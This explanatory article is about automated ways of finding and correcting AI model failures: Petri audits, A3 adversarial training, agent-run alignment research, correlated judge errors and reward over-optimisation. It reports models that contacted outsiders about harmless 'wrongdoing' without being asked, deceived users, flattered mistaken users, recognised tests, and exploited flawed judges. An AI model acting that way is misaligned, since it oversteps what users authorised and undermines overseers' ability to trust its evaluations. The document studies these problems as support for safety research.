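New prompts alone helped very little. When trained on the first-draft answers, which Claude had already written under instructions to follow the constitution, the model behaved only slightly better than with no extra training.

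Claude Sonnet 4 also produced this data itself, without help from a stronger model. It could write much better advice when given the constitution and a draft than it did by default, and fine-tuning made some of that improvement permanent.

The difference between 1% and 2% is within the margin of error, but the choice of prompts may still matter, because even the version without prompt rewriting contained a wide range of scenarios. Rewriting mainly made the prompts more realistic. In the early drafts, users introduced themselves by name and explained their situation in long, well-organised messages. Some system prompts described abilities that the model could detect it lacked, so it used its answer to reject the premise. Fixing these faults could matter more for ordinary conversations than for honeypots.

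AI-written prompts also tend to be repetitive, so Kutasov and colleagues had Claude list broad categories, then subcategories, then individual examples. For the documents about the constitution, this produced a hundred document types and several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. They also banned names that Claude used too often, including Chen, Johnson and Sarah. Banerjee and colleagues instead started each conversation from a randomly chosen description of a person. Both methods spread the data over many topics, but a category that neither the model nor the researchers think of will still be missing.

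### A judge that takes instructions

When Kutasov and colleagues selected training transcripts from their synthetic honeypots, Anthropic's existing reward model did worse than a language model prompted to check whether the assistant had taken the unethical option.

Extending a reward model to a new kind of situation takes new comparisons, but a prompted judge needs only a description of what to look for, which it can apply using what it learned in pretraining. This makes it much easier to bring unfamiliar prompts into training.

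The comparison is limited because the prompted judge was asked a specific question, while the reward model had to assess quality in general. The judge also depended on someone knowing what the failure looked like, and it would have missed any kind of misconduct that its instructions didn't mention. The modest improvement from 22% to 15% after training on the selected transcripts suggests that a transcript could pass the check without being a good example.

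### Searching for failures with Petri

A model may already handle most new prompts well, so it helps to find the ones it handles badly. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for finding them. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an AI agent discovering wrongdoing at its company. An auditor model then plays the users and simulates the tools, adapting to what the model under test does. A judge model scores the conversation for traits such as deception and sycophancy, so people can read the most worrying cases.

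In a first trial on 14 models with 111 situations, Petri found several models that tried to report their company's wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. The models were apparently responding partly to the familiar story of an employee who uncovers a secret, not just to the harm. Ordinary test prompts would not reveal this kind of false rule, because in most stories about a cover-up the secret really is harmful.

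Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the collection to 181 situations. Two auditor models each ran all of them, giving 362 conversations per tested model, and three judges scored each one. The newer models mostly behaved better than their predecessors, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. They rarely deceived users or helped with harmful requests.

Many models identified the situations as tests, so Anthropic rewrote the situations and added a classifier that sends unrealistic messages back to the auditor for revision. Together, these changes produced a median reduction of 47% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. But the changes also made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models missed them. A lower rate of unrequested actions in the more realistic version therefore does not necessarily mean better behaviour.

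Petri's scores are more useful for comparing models than as failure rates, because they depend on which situations the researchers include. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) makes this point and adds that the auditor's ability limits what it can find. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) notes that the results can also depend on the background information the auditor receives.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, it transferred the tool to an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The third version, released at the same time, can run tests with the system prompt and scaffold of a real product, which should make the test inputs more like those in actual use.

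### Training on the failures

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that make it fail. People used to do most of the searching for these inputs, by trying to provoke a model and writing down what worked. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) automated the whole cycle of finding related failures and training on them.

The A3 system starts with one example of bad behaviour, which may come from an audit. An agent guesses what about the prompt caused the failure, then proposes other kinds of prompt that might have the same effect, each a small variation on an earlier one. For each kind, it writes 20 prompts that should cause the failure and 20 similar ones for which the ordinary response is correct. It looks at the results before proposing more. After ten rounds it has 50 to 60 kinds and holds some back for testing. Another agent then fine-tunes the model repeatedly, adjusting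 the mixture of data each time.

The harmless counterparts keep the model from learning too broad a rule. For sycophancy, the failing prompts are conversations in which a user rejects a correct answer. A model trained only on those could learn to contradict users in general, which is one of the false rules that fit the correction about Norway. In the counterparts, the user is right and the model should admit its mistake.

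A3 reduced sycophancy in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On kinds of prompt held back from training, the trained model gave in to a mistaken user 5.3% of the time and wrongly resisted a correct one 1.1% of the time. On a sycophancy test from other researchers, its failure rate fell from 68% to 42%, with little change in general ability. The tests differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the much higher failure rate on the outside test suggests that the held-back prompts were fairly close to the training data, as would be expected when the same agent came up with both.

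Looking at earlier results before writing more prompts seems to help. For one family of attacks on safety training, Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler method. It generated ten times as many prompts as it needed, kept the tenth that got the worst responses, and trained the model on corrected versions. Failure rates were still 19% on familiar kinds of prompt and 12.7% on new ones, well above the 5% target. The simpler method also lacked A3's repeated adjustment of the training mixture, so the choice of prompts may not explain the whole difference between the methods.

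In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents the larger job of inventing the training methods. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with attacks. They could choose the data and the method but could not copy answers from a stronger model. They saw their scores on three to five tests for each problem, but not the test questions.

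For all ten problems, the best method also improved results on a test the agents knew nothing about. It worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the problem in nearly all of the Petri audits. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the results did not generalise. A method that improves results on several different tests is less likely to be a narrow fix.

The agents cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers. The comparison was uneven, because the human researchers submitted ideas without seeing any results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

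Chen and colleagues hid Petri from the agents in these experiments to keep it as a separate check. In another experiment, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the agents worked for a week to improve the Petri scores themselves. The scores improved on all ten problems together, but they no longer provided independent evidence. Developers who train on the failures that an audit finds therefore need to keep some quite different situations for testing, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's narrow improvement on honeypots had already shown.

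## Does more automated critique keep reducing the failures that remain?

More automated critique keeps reducing failures, but with diminishing returns, and it may never reach some of them. AI systems can write and judge millions of prompts and still miss a kind of situation that real users meet, or a mistake that all the judges share. In 2026, AI agents made substantial progress on ten kinds of failure that people had already described and built tests for. There is much less evidence about failures nobody has described, and looking for these is probably a better use of human time than labelling more answers.

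### How quickly unseen situations run out

The following model is an illustration, not a measurement of real use. Suppose every prompt belongs to one of infinitely many kinds, and the kth most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/k². The most common kind then accounts for 61% of prompts, the second for 15% and the hundredth for 0.006%. A developer draws N prompts at random from real use and trains the model on every kind that turns up. The share of use that falls in kinds missing from the sample is about

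0.69 / √N

| Prompts sampled | Kinds found | Share of use in unseen kinds | Unseen kinds among a billion prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43 | 2.2% | 22 million |
| 1 million | 1,400 | 0.07% | 690,000 |
| 1 billion | 44,000 | 0.002% | 22,000 |

A thousand times more prompts cuts the unseen share about 32-fold, because √1,000 is about 32, and no number of prompts cuts it to zero. The result depends heavily on how fast the frequencies fall. If they fell as 1/k³, a thousand times more prompts would cut the unseen share 100-fold. If they fell as 1/k^1.1, the same effort would only roughly halve it. (The 1/√n rate in the generalisation bounds for RLHF looks similar but has a different source.)

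A model can handle many new kinds of prompt well, so its failure rate can be lower than the unseen share. If it fails on 1% of prompts of unseen kinds, then after a sample of a million prompts, about 6,900 of these failures remain in every billion prompts. Training that generalises better lowers this number without any new prompts.

*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) derives a scaling law for AI systems that generate candidates, check them and retrain on the ones they accept. If the kth most common item appears with frequency proportional to 1/k^α, with α above 1, the number of attempts needed to find D different items grows in proportion to D^α. With α = 2, finding twice as many kinds of failure takes four times as many attempts.

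### Estimating the unseen share

A developer who doesn't know the frequencies can still estimate what share of new prompts will be of kinds missing from the sample. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a method for this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The developer sorts the sample into kinds, counts the kinds that appear exactly once, and divides that count by the number of prompts in the sample. In the model above, a sample of 10,000 prompts contains about 69 such kinds, so the estimate is 0.69%, which agrees with the formula.

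This works because when one prompt is removed from the sample, the rest lack its kind only if that kind appeared once in the whole sample. The share of prompts whose kind appears only once therefore estimates how often one more prompt would be of a new kind.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound for independent samples from one distribution. With 10,000 samples, the estimate of the unseen share is within about 5 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. That margin is much larger than 0.69%, but the bound has to hold for every distribution, and the method does better on some than on others. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) reports that the method's error shrinks at the best possible rate when frequencies follow a power law, as they do in the model above. No method can estimate the unseen share reliably for every distribution, according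 to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014).

The estimate also depends on how the developer sorts prompts into kinds. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one honeypot when the prompt gave the AI a random name. A developer who sorted prompts by topic would count that honeypot as a familiar kind regardless of the name, so the estimate would be too low.

### When an AI system writes the prompts

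The estimate describes the source that produced the sample. Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 prompts for a customer service agent, and every kind appears at least twice. The estimated unseen share is then zero, which shows only that the generator has started to repeat itself. If 2% of real requests are of a kind the generator never writes, at least 2% of real requests will still be of unseen kinds after a billion generated prompts.

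Software testing has the same problem. Many developers use fuzzers, which feed random inputs to a program to make it fail, and some use the results to estimate how many bugs the fuzzer has missed. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that such an estimate depends on the fuzzer's random inputs, not on how people use the software. They apply the same calculation to user reports, so one bug on the sign-in screen counts for more than ten bugs in an obscure menu. Their upper bound holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimated bound was at or above the true probability in just 53% of samples.

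Training a generator on its own successes can narrow it further. In one model that Avestimehr and colleagues analyse, each accepted item raises the probability of generating similar items in the next round. These advantages add up, and the generator may never produce some items it could have produced at the start. Pulling the generator back towards a fixed, broad distribution in every round prevents this, but doesn't add anything that distribution lacks.

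The checker's mistakes also matter more as new failures become harder to find. Suppose half of the failures that an AI system proposes are not real, and a checker wrongly accepts 1% of these. False discoveries then make up 0.5% of all proposals. If 10% of proposals are real and new, there are 20 real discoveries for every false one. If only 0.1% are, there are five false discoveries for every real one, even though the checker is just as accurate. A developer who trained on all these discoveries would then mostly be correcting behaviour that was already fine.

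### Judges that make the same mistakes

Early work on AI critics mainly tested whether they could help people at all. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to critique summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) did the same for code. Reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors, although it also reported bugs that didn't exist.

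A developer can try to remove a critic's mistakes by taking a majority vote among several critics. If three critics are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three are wrong on the same answers, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and a hundred critics with those same errors would do no better.

AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grading overrated weaker models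 because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated models better than the grader, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions the grader had got wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what a panel of such judges is worth. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is approximately

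k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Here φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. However many similar judges someone adds, the number cannot exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

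Each of these items had been labelled by 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. Many were ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be readings that a large minority of people would accept. But the nine judges were also worth only two votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. By the same measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three sentence datasets, so people also share errors, though less than the judges do.

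Judges with different designs can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. When Jev, one of the decision models, made its most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For another decision model, they did so 86.5% of the time, compared with 48% if the errors had been independent.

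Rao and Callison-Burch note that the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. In that case, some of the shared errors come from incomplete instructions, which a person could correct by adding a sentence. The vendors' more expensive models repeated the errors, so using them did not help much.

### Models that grade their own work

A shared blind spot matters most when a model grades itself, as DeepSeek-V4 does during training. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains no commas or whether code passes a test. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass an answer if they had written it themselves.

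GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to wrongly pass its own code than code from unrelated models. It was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so such errors were rare overall. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing code will probably misunderstand it again when judging that code, so the bias could arise without favouritism.

Not all models favour their own answers. *UDA* (2025) found that on one test some models overrated their own answers by up to 90% and others underrated theirs by up to 38%. In experiments by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

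### Optimising hard against an imperfect judge

Training can amplify a judge's mistakes because it reinforces answers that the judge overrates. If a reward model gives slightly higher scores to confident medical claims, a little training against it may still improve the answers overall. Much more training will push the model towards the claims that sound most confident, whether or not they are true. This is over-optimisation, in which the judge's score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers stops improving or falls.

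Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation in 2022 with a fixed reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models on its preferences, optimised answers against those, and then scored the answers with the fixed model. That score first rose in proportion to the square root of the drift from the starting model, then fell. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that over-optimisation also occurs with DPO and when a judge selects among finished answers, so changing the training algorithm doesn't avoid it.

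More training data for the judge postpones the decline, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted drift, measured by the KL divergence. The formula has the same shape as a simple selection problem. The best of 100 random draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9.

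The formula also implies that the allowed drift, K, should grow with log M, so a thousand times more comparisons justify only about seven more units of drift. Allowing less drift than this wastes some of the information in the comparisons, and allowing more increases the risk of over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of preferences and much smaller ones as judges, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak scores closely, but a curve based on log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the exact form remains uncertain. Both imply steeply diminishing returns. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and used neither reinforcement learning nor human preferences.

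In the main runs, the large reward model served as the standard of quality, so the preferences were correct by definition. In other runs, random noise reversed about a third of the preferences, and the improvement still followed much the same curve. But collecting more comparisons from an AI judge doesn't correct the mistakes it makes consistently, because the added data trains the reward model to match the judge, including those mistakes. A model that has learned to score well with its grader will exploit the same errors.

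### Ten failures with known tests

An August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues tested automated correction by having AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten known failures in small open models. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could read each other's results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

The table shows the fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that the best method closed on the tests the agents were trying to improve. The last column describes the hidden test the researchers used to check generalisation.

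| Failure | Gap closed | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flawed goals | 96% | Choices in text adventure games |
| Deception under pressure | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | Tasks with tools |
| Complying with attacks | 67% | An unseen family of attacks |
| Social bias | 60% | New occupations and scenes |
| Violating privacy | 57% | A different privacy law |
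| Seeking power | 41% | New games from a familiar test |
| Claims that a source does not support | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 26% | Repeated pushback over several turns |

The best methods beat the original model on all ten hidden tests, but some of these tests were much further from the familiar ones than others. Moving from text to tasks with tools, for example, is a bigger change than moving to new games from the same collection.

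The agents' success depended on having several tests for each failure. Chen and colleagues let one team of agents work on only one test of whether the model obeys hidden instructions. The team closed 70.9% of the gap on that test but 2.0% on a second test, and on a third the model got worse. Three larger teams, each working on a single test of whether the model complies with attacks, also made almost no progress on average on tests they had not seen.

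Returns may also diminish when the tests are varied. Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit four methods for reducing deception, from the bottom to the top of the agents' ranking. The original model scored 7.5 out of 10, where lower is safer. The method in the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 and the top method 5.7, so there was no measurable improvement from the middle to the top. The pattern was similar for instructions hidden in data, where the middle method achieved nearly all of the gain. Because they audited so few methods, the researchers treat whether returns diminish as an open question.

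As a side effect, all ten winning methods lowered scores on a test of following ordinary instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The agents' rules excluded any method that clearly damaged general abilities, but the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Automated search can therefore reduce the failures it measures while slightly increasing others.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, though the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. On deception, the agents had a large lead over the average human idea, but Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

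Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. Five agents that each started from a different human idea tried more varied methods at first than five that shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts.

Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit in about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. Sonnet 5 had optimised for this audit, which covered only the ten known failures, so the scores do not show that the corrected model was almost as safe overall as the released one.

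### Failures that nobody has described

Before these agents started, people had named each failure, built tests for it and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from every test. Even the Petri audits started from a description of the failure, though the auditor invented new scenarios. The study is therefore good evidence that agents can fix a described failure in unfamiliar situations, but little evidence about failures that nobody has described.

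Chen and colleagues list failures that are hard to test for as the first way automated correction could go wrong. Some failures have no test because they are new, and others because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one, so the agents have no score to improve. Some failures may also appear only after days of agentic work, so each attempt to fix them would take much longer than 30 minutes of training and a quick test.

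Correcting known failures could still reduce unknown ones if it changes something general in the model. OpenAI's model with beneficial traits improved in many areas after training only on health conversations. A direct test would have agents correct nine failures, then measure whether a tenth that they hadn't been told about also declined.

Open-ended search can also discover failures. In its first trial, Petri found models that reported harmless activities as wrongdoing, which few people would have thought to test for. But its judge may miss failures that the scoring criteria don't mention. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict a new system's failures from those of earlier versions, and building tools that turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test.

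### Where human attention is worth most

A developer who already has many human comparisons gains little from one more. If the formula from Aouad and colleagues held beyond the range they tested, going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 would raise the achievable improvement by less than 3%. The extra comparisons would cost $390,000 at $1.30 each, the estimate Banerjee and colleagues use.

A principle affects far more answers than a label, which affects only one comparison. If a person adds "check that the recall happened before issuing refunds" to a judge's instructions, the judge can apply it to every relevant conversation, old or new. But a badly worded principle produces the same error wherever the judge applies it, so a developer needs to test principles on real answers before training on them.

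People can also find kinds of situation that the generator never writes. Suppose 2% of real conversations are of one such kind. Someone who reads 200 conversations chosen at random has a 98% chance of seeing at least one, and an AI system can then write thousands of variations. Random reading won't find a kind that occurs once in a million conversations. Finding that kind takes automated search, reports from users or an expert who knows what could go wrong. In the theory developed by Avestimehr and colleagues, human input helps most when the generator has almost no chance of producing anything new.

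AI judges need human checks even when they agree. In Kohli's main experiment, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. Having people review only the cases on which judges disagree would save time, but it would have missed those 29 errors. If people check a random sample of verdicts, including unanimous ones, the developer can estimate the judges' error rate, and the errors they find may suggest which principle is missing.

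AI judges can replace only some of the human labels needed for such checks. Kohli cites a theorem by Dorner and colleagues showing that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed to measure that model's performance, even after the best possible correction for the judge's bias. A developer testing its most capable model usually has no more capable judge available.
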